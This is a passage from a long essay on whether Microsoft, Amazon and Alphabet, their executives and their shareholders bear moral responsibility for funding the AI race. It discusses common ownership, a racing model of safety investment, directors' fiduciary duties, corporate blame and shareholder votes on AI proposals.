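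Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result in 2022. The airline study's measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on the route. Those shares can move with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership, such as a change in demand. When the critics separated the two parts, the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. They also found that the result depended on how the study treated airlines in bankruptcy, whose shareholders have little control. Other critics doubt that investment funds, many of which track an index, would try to influence fares.

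The evidence that common ownership reduces competition is therefore contested even for airlines, where the funds have voting rights that Amazon and Google lack at Anthropic. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), a Russian summary of an article by Lee Hepner in the newsletter *BIG*, says that the cross-holdings may weaken competition on price but do not prove that the companies are deliberately avoiding it.

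The partners can influence the labs in a way that an index fund can't, because they decide who gets scarce chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". A partner with stakes in two labs could slow the race by refusing to give either an advantage for launching early, or it could help whichever lab it owned more of. If common ownership does weaken competition, the result may be higher prices for Claude and ChatGPT, which would benefit an investor in both labs but would not give the safety staff at either lab more time.

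### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model that can help combine these two arguments. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

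Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens when:

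*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by merging teams and agreeing on common aims. They do not discuss shared ownership, but it might work similarly. Suppose whoever controls a lab cares only about the value of its investments, and success would be worth the same to any lab. Google owns all of Gemini and 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would value Anthropic's success about 0.13 times as much as Gemini's, and its enmity towards Anthropic would be about 0.87. The table assumes that *μ* is 1 and that all the teams have the same enmity.

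| Case | Teams | Enmity | Safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate labs | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| An investor funds a third | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Each lab's owner also holds 13.4% of each rival | 3 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Each lab's owner also holds half of each rival | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% |

In this model, funding a third lab raises the risk by 17 percentage points, and shareholdings the size of Google's remove only about five of those points. To cancel the third lab's effect, enmity would have to fall to two-thirds, so each owner would need to hold a third of each rival.

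Even the 62% is too favourable to the partners, because the model assumes that everyone's enmity falls. Google controls Gemini, so its shares in Anthropic could make it slightly less eager to win. But those shares give Anthropic's founders, who control Anthropic, no reason to want Gemini to succeed. Amazon's shares in two labs may change what Amazon wants without changing how either lab behaves.

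A shared supplier might also increase the risk by passing information between labs. When two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the risk in the model rises from 50% to 67%, the same increase as adding a third team. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a leading team takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. A supplier that sees both labs' plans could reveal to one, even by accident, how close the other is. No source found so far shows that this has happened.

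### What the model leaves out

In the model, adding a competitor sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. When *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. So whether funding another lab makes things worse depends on how much a lab can gain by cutting corners, which nobody has measured.

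The teams are also identical except for their luck, so the model can't represent a lab that takes more care than its rivals and encourages them to do the same, which is how Anthropic's supporters would describe it. The model has only one race, with one winner, whereas real labs launch a new AI system every few months and a losing lab's system can also do harm. It leaves out investors and suppliers, so it can't show that money makes every lab faster as well as adding new ones. Each team counts a disaster as no worse than a total failure, although it could be much worse for everyone else. The percentages are useful for comparing cases, but not for estimating the real danger.

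### Each deal or the whole portfolio?

Suppose two neighbours are quarrelling over a fence, and a shopkeeper sells one of them a shotgun. The next day he mentions this to the other neighbour and sells him a shotgun too. The shopkeeper created part of the demand for the second gun by selling the first. That is the worst thing he did, but we miss it if we judge the sales one at a time, because each may look reasonable given that a man is entitled to protect himself.

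We should judge a company's motives and foresight by its whole portfolio, including its cloud business. A company that backs both Anthropic and OpenAI knows that funding one puts pressure on the other. It can't defend each investment by saying that the lab had to keep up with its rival if the company is also funding that rival.

We should judge a company's contribution deal by deal, because backing two labs is not automatically twice as bad as backing one. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic in November 2025 and Amazon's in OpenAI three months later created no new competitor, since both labs were already at the frontier and had other funders. The investments gave the labs more money to race with, but they may also have made Microsoft slightly less eager for OpenAI to win and Amazon slightly less eager for Anthropic to. They probably add less blame than we would assume from the number of deals.

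The earlier deals are more serious. When Google and Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, it was much smaller, and their money and computing power helped it become a third serious competitor alongside OpenAI and Google. If the simplest version of the model is roughly right, adding that competitor increased the danger by more than their shares in Anthropic could have reduced it. Their best defence is that Anthropic would be more careful than the others. That defence works only if they had good reason to believe this when they invested and their terms left Anthropic free to be careful.

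## Does a duty to shareholders excuse racing?

The directors of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, invest other people's money, much of it pension savings. A director who thinks the AI race is dangerous could keep his own savings out of it, but he may feel he can't make that choice for the savers, because he agreed to make their money grow. A company that holds back will lose customers to one that doesn't, and he believes the law forbids him to give up profit for the sake of strangers.

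A duty to shareholders excuses racing only if the law requires directors to put profit first and if that duty can make it morally acceptable to endanger everyone else.

### What directors owe

Directors have a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company and its shareholders. But under the business judgment rule, judges will usually let a decision stand, even one they think foolish, if the directors made it in good faith, after informing themselves properly and without a conflict of interest. The rule protects directors who make cautious decisions as well as those who make bold ones.

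Directors' duties depend on the state where the company is incorporated. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose statute requires directors to act in good faith, with ordinary prudence, and in a way they reasonably believe to be in the company's best interests. The statute doesn't mention maximising profit. Alphabet and Amazon have long been Delaware corporations, and no source found so far reports that either has moved. Delaware court decisions matter most for those two, though courts in other states often find them persuasive.

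### Must directors maximise profit?

People who think a duty to shareholders excuses racing usually cite *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford's company dominated the car market and had gradually cut the price of a car from $900 to $440, according to Casebriefs' *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*. Ford wanted to cut prices further and build a huge new factory instead of paying special dividends. The Dodge brothers, who owned shares, sued. Ford gave the court the impression that he thought the company had made too much money.

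Michigan's highest court ordered Ford to pay a dividend. It said that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that goal but may not replace it with another. Yet the court refused to stop construction of the factory, because judges are not business experts. Roe (2021) points out that the construction required a great deal of cash, so Henry Ford had an ordinary business reason for keeping some of the money.

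Scholars disagree about how much the famous sentence matters. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark, while Bainbridge (2023), in *The Profit Motive*, argues that it was good law and still is. Even if Bainbridge is right, the court let the directors decide what would be profitable.

A Delaware court came closer to supporting the excuse in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, let most people advertise for free. Its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way even after they died, so they adopted a plan to stop anyone from buying a large block of its shares. EBay, which owned 28.4% of the company, sued. The judge admired their wish to serve the public but struck down the plan. He wrote that they had chosen to run a business corporation and taken eBay's money, and that "Inc." after the name had to mean they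 would promote its value for shareholders.

In the same opinion, the judge said that courts applying the business judgment rule would not question directors' rational belief that higher wages, for example, ultimately benefit shareholders. He used a stricter test for the share plan because directors can use such plans to protect their own positions. Courts would normally apply the more lenient business judgment rule to a decision to delay a product. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they openly rejected the aim of making money for shareholders, and a board can delay a launch without doing that.

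In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for some kinds of contraception. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the law today doesn't require companies to seek profit "at the expense of everything else" (quoted in the Acton Institute's *Justice Alito*). Johnson's *Corporate Law After Hobby Lobby* notes that the Court had never before addressed the purpose of corporations, and agrees that state law lets them pursue any lawful purpose. The case is weaker support for Microsoft's directors than it sounds, because the family owned the company and agreed about its values, whereas Microsoft has millions of shareholders who may disagree. The Court was also interpreting a law on religious freedom, and the states make most corporate law.

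### When directors must pay attention

Directors can break their duty by paying too little attention to danger. *Caremark* (1996), another Delaware case, established that they must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because the facts he alleged suggested that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Jones Day (2019) explains that boards need such systems for whatever is "mission critical" to the business.

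Safety is surely critical to a company that releases a frontier model under its own name. It is less clear that *Marchand* requires Amazon's directors to monitor how Anthropic tests Claude, since Anthropic is a separate company. Shareholders also rarely win these cases. Goodwin (2019) says they must show bad faith, for instance that directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored clear warnings. Still, the law encourages boards to ask for regular reports on AI safety. Alphabet's board created a Risk & Compliance Committee in October 2025, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026).

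James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to turn the duty to shareholders into a duty to protect society. He argued that most shareholders own shares in many companies, so they lose when Meta harms the rest of the economy. The same argument applies to AI, because an index fund that owns shares in Microsoft also owns shares in banks and hospital companies that a dangerous model might damage. Laster (2024) dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors must serve shareholders' interests only as owners of that one company, and that governments should deal with the harm the company does to outsiders.

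Laster, a Delaware judge, called it a caricature to say that directors' duty to shareholders requires them to ignore harm to outsiders. A company that does enough harm becomes a pariah and loses value, so directors "can and should" consider social harm when deciding what will make the company valuable in the long run. They also can't break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) raises the concern that some of his broad wording casts doubt on what boards may do voluntarily. It describes Delaware law as allowing boards to reduce harm to outsiders without compelling them to.

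### How much room does a board have?

Suppose a hyperscaler will earn an extra $3 billion by launching a chatbot now instead of in six months. Its safety staff think launching now adds a 5% chance of an accident. The accident would cost the company $40 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and do another $100 billion of harm to outsiders, which the company would never have to pay for. The added risk has an expected cost to the company of $2 billion, so shareholders gain $1 billion on average from the early launch.

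If the directors believe the chance is 8%, the expected cost to the company is $3.2 billion, and shareholders do better if it waits. Nobody can measure such a chance to within three percentage points. A board that honestly settles on 8%, records its reasons and waits has little to fear from a court. The law is a real obstacle only for directors who are sure that waiting will cost shareholders money in the long run and say they will wait anyway.

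Directors can defend safety conditions on an investment in the same way. For example, a condition that made a ruinous accident at Anthropic less likely would protect the value of Amazon's stake, and so protect Amazon's shareholders. No source found so far reports that a shareholder sued Google for holding back its chatbot Meena in 2020.

The labs' own directors have even more freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their boards must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. A partner's duty to its own shareholders doesn't change what a lab's directors owe to others.

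But the law also lets the board in the example launch now. At a 5% chance, the early launch gains shareholders $1 billion and imposes an expected cost of $5 billion on outsiders, but the directors have no general duty to count that cost. So the law leaves the choice to the directors, who need a moral defence if they choose to race.

### Can a promise to shareholders justify endangering strangers?

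A guardian's promise to look after an orphan's farm gives him a good reason to work hard for her and to spend her money on her instead of on other children. But the promise doesn't allow him to poison the neighbours' well to get a better harvest, because the neighbours never agreed to the promise. The orphan can't give him permission either, since she has no right to poison the well herself. Likewise, if shareholders may not endanger strangers for money, they can't authorise directors to do it for them.

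The duty to shareholders is a better reason for refusing to give to charity than for releasing a product without proper testing. If someone asks Microsoft to give $5 billion to medical research, its directors can reasonably reply that the money isn't theirs to give away. That reply doesn't apply to testing, because testing a product properly isn't a gift to the people it might harm.

The economist Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of profit-seeking, accepted some limits on it. In his 1970 essay "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", he argued that executives work for the owners, who generally want as much money as possible. He said an executive who spends that money on social causes is in effect taxing the owners without having been elected. But he also said that companies must obey the law and "ethical custom", and compete without deception or fraud.

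The implications for racing are unclear. Friedman's limits seem to rule it out, since most people's ethical customs forbid endangering strangers for money. But he also objected to executives spending more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interests required, which suggests that he would have left much of AI safety to the government. That approach works only if the government regulates, and there were few rules for AI when Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

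The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reply that some harm is much cheaper to prevent than to repair. Shareholders can give their dividends to charity, but they can't easily undo what the company did to earn them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites their example that not burning coal is more efficient than cleaning the air afterwards. Similarly, a lab can test a model before launch much more easily than its shareholders can compensate everyone the model later harms.

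The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a stricter account in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He thinks society lets companies compete hard for profit because competition in a well-functioning market gives people what they want at low cost. That reason doesn't apply when a company profits from a market failure, for example by imposing harm on outsiders or selling to customers who can't judge the product, so he holds that companies shouldn't exploit such failures even when the law allows it. Racing can involve both, since outsiders bear part of the risk and customers can't see which tests the lab skipped.

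Someone could also use Heath's argument to defend speed. Companies don't capture all the benefits of their inventions, so the market may produce useful AI too slowly. This is a good reason to support research but a weak defence of cutting tests, because customers can have nearly all the benefits of a well-tested model a few months later. The defence is stronger if the model would save lives in those months.

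Heath also thinks companies shouldn't oppose regulation that corrects market failures. Leo Strine, the judge who wrote the *Marchand* opinion, is similarly sceptical of relying on companies' goodwill. He argues for outside regulation of how companies use AI and warns against letting them undermine it (Strine 2025). A company can't consistently say that safety is the government's job while trying to stop the government from doing it.

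### How profit pressure wears down good intentions

Even directors who know all this may find it hard to resist pressure to put profit first. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to describe how a company can gradually give up its social aims. A bidder offers shareholders a high price, planning to raise profits by doing something harmful. Each shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she sells even if she would prefer the company to behave well. Directors who want to keep control therefore do the harmful thing first. Many directors also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

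*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from ordinary shareholders but left them exposed to a greater threat from employees and cloud suppliers. Both labs gave these groups valuable stakes, making them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". A supplier that expects a fixed payment tends to prefer caution because it wants its customer to survive. Once it owns shares, it also gains if a gamble succeeds, and unlike most shareholders it can cripple the lab by withdrawing its services. The chapter describes its account of Altman's reinstatement as partly speculative, but Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff fits that account well.

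If the chapter is right, the partners are a poor example of companies unable to resist market pressure, because they pass that pressure on to labs that tried to escape it. Microsoft's directors can say that their shareholders expect growth, but Microsoft chose to take a large stake in a lab whose structure put its mission first.

Other scholars doubt that such structures deserve protection. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare the labs with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Its directors could also put a social mission ahead of the interests of its owner, Unilever. According to the paper's abstract, which LexBlog reproduces, these directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One company is thin evidence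 about AI labs, but the case is a fair warning that directors can make bad decisions even when they are free from investors' control.

### How much does the pressure excuse?

The partners face real pressure from investors. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI, and Microsoft's shares fell when OpenAI dismissed Altman. An executive who delays a product while rivals launch theirs may lose his bonus or his job. Pressure often reduces the blame people deserve for what they do, but it may not reduce an executive's blame and the company's by the same amount.

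The excuse is weaker for companies this large. The takeover that Hart and Zingales describe hardly threatens Microsoft or Amazon, because almost nobody could afford to buy them. Alphabet's directors are safer still. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that the board won every vote, thanks partly to a class of shares that carry ten votes each. Without those shares, most of the voting power would have opposed the company's pay programme. Google's leaders therefore can't say that ordinary shareholders would have removed them for delaying Bard.

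Investors can punish haste too, as they did when Bard's error in its promotional video sent Google's shares down.

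## Is the company to blame, or its executives?

Fear of losing his job may partly excuse an executive who rushes a product, but it can't excuse Microsoft, which has no job to lose. This difference matters only if we can blame Microsoft as well as the people who run it, and some philosophers think only people can deserve blame.

The dispute matters because blame can seem to disappear when many people make a decision together. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company running it had very poor safety standards, yet nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) calls this kind of shortfall a "responsibility gap". Each person involved may have done little or nothing wrong, so their individual blame adds up to far less than the disaster seems to deserve, and blaming only individuals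 leaves nobody responsible for the rest.

List doesn't think a gap proves that companies can be to blame. A freak stampede may injure people even though nobody did anything wrong, and then there is no blame to assign. The ferry disaster may have been like that. To blame the company, we have to show that it is the kind of thing that can do wrong.

### Can a company make up its own mind?

The philosopher Peter French gave the best-known argument that a company itself can be to blame in 1979. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, which settles who decides what and which policies they must follow. He imagined three executives deciding whether the oil company Gulf should join a uranium cartel. Each may vote for private reasons, but if they vote to join in line with the company's procedures and policies, French argued, then Gulf itself has joined the cartel for its own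 reasons.

French first concluded that companies are full moral persons. Thomas Donaldson, who agreed that companies can be responsible, asked whether we want them to have the right to vote, and French dropped the claim. He later argued only that a company can be responsible if it can make plans, weigh reasons for and against them, and change its behaviour when people criticise it.

List, who developed his theory with Philip Pettit, sets three conditions for holding a company responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and have a free choice. Companies are often better than individuals at gathering information. List suggests that a company has a free choice if its board could have taken a safer course, and perhaps even considered one. Its ability to make moral judgements depends on how its founders and managers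 have organised it. Microsoft has written principles for AI and employs people to apply them, so it would be odd for it to claim that it can't consider such questions.

List and Pettit also argue that a company's judgements can differ from those of everyone in it. Suppose three directors agree that their company will launch a chatbot if and only if it is safe and will sell.

| Director | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Should we launch? |
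|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ahmed | Yes | No | No |
| Clive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors reject the launch by two to one if they vote on it directly, but the company launches if they vote on the two questions and follow the majority answers. With a third question, such as whether the servers can cope, all three directors might oppose a launch that the majority answers support, because each says no to a different question.

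The board can't solve the problem by always voting on the launch. It would then have concluded that the chatbot was safe and would sell, but decided not to launch it, even though the board had agreed to launch if both were true. To keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List concludes that we can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members.

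Suppose the board votes on the two questions, and the chatbot turns out to be unsafe. Clive had said it was unsafe, Ahmed had opposed the launch for a different reason, and Joan had made an honest mistake. It looks as if the company did something wrong although hardly anyone in it did. But somebody chose that voting procedure, and Ahmed and Clive could have objected when they saw the result. The example is good evidence that a company can reach a judgement of its own, but weaker evidence that it can bear blame that no person shares.

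### What a company lacks

In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that blame for a deliberate act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out with their own body, and that a company has no mind or body with which to do this. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he added that individual members are always causally responsible for what their company does, and that the company has only "as if" intentions. Even a thermostat meets List's minimum definition of an agent, since it registers the temperature and acts to reach a target, but Velasquez could fairly reply that it doesn't want anything.

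If blame requires a conscious mind, Velasquez is right that a company can't be blamed, because even List thinks companies have no conscious experience. But we often blame someone to get an explanation, an apology or better behaviour, and a company can provide all of these without being conscious.

David Rönnegard argues that companies can't be moral agents because they lack autonomy. He has also argued that the intentions of a company's members add up to an intention of the company only if every member shares them, which almost never happens. The usual answer to the point about autonomy is the three-director example, in which the company's decision differs from what most of its directors want. Rönnegard's supporters could reply that the voting rule just mechanically turned three opinions into a result.

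Another objection is that groups can act, but a company with many thousands of employees is not small and organised enough to count as an agent, whereas its board or executive team may be. On this view, we should blame Microsoft's leadership team rather than Microsoft itself.

John Hasnas, a professor at Georgetown University, thinks the argument about minds and intentions is mostly a waste of time. In *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2012), he argues that companies can already pay compensation, obey regulations and suffer public criticism without being morally responsible, so the only thing responsibility would add is a justification for punishing the company as a whole. He thinks such punishment is always unjust because it falls on innocent people. He blames the loss of about 85,000 jobs on the decision to prosecute the accounting firm Arthur Andersen rather than the one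 partner who had pleaded guilty. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, his reply to Pettit, grants for the sake of argument that companies can bear responsibility, but still denies that they should.

This is a strong argument against punishments that destroy companies, but a weaker one against blaming them. Hasnas says "the company was reckless" is convenient shorthand for a statement about certain people. That reading works while those people are still there. Suppose a chemical company poisoned a river forty years ago and everyone who worked there then has died. The company could pay for the damage without being to blame, as Hasnas says, but it could hardly apologise unless the wrong was in some sense its own.

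### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson wanted to ask what each official did, knew and could have done instead, rather than blame only the government as a whole or only the minister at the top. Under this approach, an adviser can't escape blame just because someone else signed the order.

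His approach also works for companies, even if we haven't decided whether a company can be an agent. But it requires a fairly full record of who did what. We have part of such a record for one important decision, Microsoft's choice to back OpenAI.

### How Microsoft decided to back OpenAI

In early 2018 several senior people at Microsoft had doubts about OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI. Eric Horvitz, another senior researcher, had suggested working together on "extending human intellect with AI" instead of on beating humans, but sensed little interest. In March, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, learned that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. He wondered whether its large donors knew, and couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so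 that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

By June 2019 Scott was more worried about Google. Satya Nadella forwarded Scott's email on the subject to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and said they would make sure Microsoft's infrastructure staff carried out the investment. Hood left the high cap on profits to Altman, calling it "Sam's call". According to Nadella, he and Scott then drove the decision, although Bill Gates preferred to build in-house.

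Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown* (2026) calls Nadella's testimony on 11 May 2026 a pivotal moment in the trial. He described Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a "one-way door", meaning a decision that is very hard to reverse. GeekWire quotes him as saying that Microsoft was handing OpenAI much of the development of its core technology and "taking a massive dependency" on it.

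French would say Microsoft made this decision, because its officers used its procedures and acted for its reasons, such as catching up with Google and selling more cloud services. Microsoft also seems able to respond to criticism, as French's later theory requires. After Musk complained in September 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, its executives discussed this perception at a meeting, and Nadella said they should consider Musk's point of view. GeekWire doesn't report that anything changed as a result. Velasquez would say Nadella and Scott made the decision and others helped.

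### What Nadella and Scott chose

One way to separate an executive's choice from the company's incentives is to ask whether another capable person in the job would have made the same choice.

Microsoft's position in the market would have led almost anyone running the company in 2019 to spend heavily on AI. Google was ahead, and Microsoft owned a cloud business that would profit from selling computing power. Even Gates, who opposed the size of the bet on OpenAI, wanted Microsoft to develop AI.

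Competition doesn't explain why Microsoft chose OpenAI. Gates faced the same competitors and preferred to build in-house, and Microsoft had turned down a large deal with OpenAI only two years earlier, although on different terms. Since people who knew the company well disagreed about what it should do, its incentives can't have determined the decision. Nadella and Scott made that decision and should be held accountable for it.

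However, critics of racing object mainly to the race itself, and Nadella and Scott were choosing between two ways of competing in it. If Gates had prevailed, Microsoft would still have competed with Google, but directly rather than through OpenAI. Backing OpenAI probably did produce a serious rival to Google sooner, since Scott believed that Microsoft was years behind. But GeekWire's reporting doesn't suggest that Gates objected on safety grounds, and no source found so far shows that anyone at Microsoft proposed staying out of the race.

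By April 2022, when Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM, Microsoft had much less room to choose. It had moved scarce machines from its own teams to OpenAI and depended on OpenAI's models. A new chief executive would have found it hard to stop, so the company's situation explains more of the $10 billion investment in 2023 than of the first billion in 2019. This reduces Nadella's blame for the later investment only slightly, because he had helped put Microsoft in that situation. Seven years after the first investment, he called it a one-way door. We don't know whether he already thought in 2019 that it would be hard to reverse, but if he did, he had a strong reason to ask before investing how OpenAI would behave once Microsoft depended on it.

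In the 2019 messages that GeekWire quotes, Microsoft's executives discuss Google, the profit cap, cloud revenue and infrastructure, but none of them asks how OpenAI would decide whether a model was safe to release. They may have discussed this in messages that Musk's lawyers left out, and the joint safety board followed in 2021. But if nobody asked, this is an example of the problem of many hands, because Scott could judge the technology well and Hood the finances without either of them thinking that safety was their job.

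We can blame Microsoft for approving a large and risky investment without making anyone responsible for the risk to the public. We can also blame Nadella, who could have given somebody that responsibility. List holds that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, authorising them, or designing how the group makes them. As chief executive, Nadella had a part in all three. Microsoft's directors could also authorise or refuse major investments. Brad Smith sent them projected returns in January 2023, but no source found so far shows whether they asked about safety.

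### The executives whose messages we haven't read

Suppose two brothers often stole apples from a neighbour, and only one kept a diary. The diary is good evidence against him, but it would be unfair to conclude that he was the worse thief.

We know more about Nadella's decisions than about those of executives at Google and Amazon. No source found so far shows who at either company first proposed investing in Anthropic, who objected or what the finance chiefs thought of the terms. Someone at Amazon may have called its investment irreversible and made it anyway, or asked the safety questions that Nadella seems not to have asked. Until we know, we can criticise Nadella for what he did, but we can't say that he behaved worse than his counterparts.

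The same caution applies within Microsoft. People who settle things by phone leave less evidence than people who send emails. We know Gates's opinion only through Nadella's deposition, and Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision only after the investment had made Microsoft a great deal of money. Executives usually claim responsibility for successes more readily than for failures, and if OpenAI had collapsed in 2020, they might have said more about the committee that approved the deal.

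### Can both answer for it?

Blaming Microsoft doesn't excuse Nadella and Scott. If Velasquez is right, they and their colleagues bear all the blame there is. If French and List are right, Microsoft is also to blame, but that doesn't reduce the blame its executives deserve, just as Omar's guilt didn't reduce Ruth's when they burned down the barn.

In practice, though, a company can shield its executives by apologising in its own name and paying fines with its own money, and the public may never learn who made the decision. The executives then have little reason to act differently next time. Critics should therefore ask who approved a deal and what that person knew, even when they also blame the company.

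Blaming only Nadella would be just as mistaken. If he resigned, his successor would inherit the same contracts with OpenAI, cloud business and reasons to hurry. Nadella would still be to blame for what he did, but Microsoft would have to decide what to do about OpenAI without him.

List suggests that the law could bar powerful companies from high-stakes fields until they have procedures that make them fit to answer for what they do. One such procedure would require a company investing in a frontier lab to name an executive who must find out how the lab tests its models and report to the board before the board approves the investment. If the executive failed to ask, or the board ignored the answer, we would know which people to blame as well as which company.

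## Are the partners' own shareholders responsible?

Shareholders elect the board of directors, and executives answer to the board, so in principle the owners of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet could tell all three companies to slow down. But these owners range from founders who can outvote everyone else to nurses whose pension funds hold a few shares, so each owner's responsibility should depend largely on how much influence they have.

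### Who controls the votes

Alphabet's founders control it through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet (2026) reports that Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, which gives them a majority. Together they own less than 12% of the company, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal published by PRI, a UN-backed investor network.

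Jeff Bezos owns 8.8% of Amazon, according to Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026). He chairs the board, but the other shareholders can outvote him. Microsoft has no dominant owner. Insiders hold 0.03% of its shares and institutions about 71%, according to MarketBeat's *Retail Employees Superannuation Pty Ltd as trustee for Retail Employees Superannuation Trust*.

The largest of these institutions are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which run index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company in a market, usually in proportion to each company's size. BlackRock holds 6.8% of Amazon, as does Vanguard's main investment arm, and State Street has about 4.3% of Microsoft. At Alphabet, BlackRock has only 2.5% of the votes because of the founders' special shares.

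The money in these funds belongs mostly to savers, but the managers usually cast the votes. BlackRock reported sole power to vote about 90% of the ordinary Alphabet shares it managed. Each saver's stake is tiny. Someone with $10,000 in Microsoft owns roughly one 360-millionth of the company. Even the buyer in MarketBeat's headline, an Australian pension fund set up for shop workers, owns only about six millionths of Microsoft, which is its fifth-largest reported holding.

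### What shareholders have asked about AI

Shareholders in American companies can put proposals on the ballot at the annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report or a change of policy, and the board can usually ignore the result. In December 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and won about 21% of the vote. A year later Microsoft's shareholders rejected three more proposals on AI risks. The board had opposed them, saying Microsoft already had suitable safeguards, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*.

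At Microsoft's December 2025 shareholder meeting, a proposal for a report on how the company oversees the data used in AI won 13.4% of the vote (Microsoft, 2025). One about AI tools for oil and gas companies won 8.8%, and one about censorship by AI won 0.7%. Two human rights proposals won much more support, at 27.5% and 26.3%, after a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, GeekWire reports.

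About 1.14 billion shares, 15% of the company, counted for neither side because their owners held them through brokers and sent no voting instructions. Many probably belonged to small investors. If all those owners had voted in favor, support would have risen to about 41% for the more popular human rights proposal and 29% for the proposal on AI data. Small investors could have sent the board a stronger message, but they couldn't have passed either proposal on their own.

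In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on four AI proposals and another that would give every share one vote. The filers, the board's answers and the official results come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The last column estimates the results without the founders' votes, assuming both founders followed the board's advice.

| What the proposal asked for | Lead filer | Board's answer | Votes in favour | Without Page and Brin |
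|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | Existing rules cover it | 12.2% | 31% |
| Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | Google's AI Principles already reduce the risk | 9.3% | 23% |
| AI oversight written into the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee | 3.7% | 9% |
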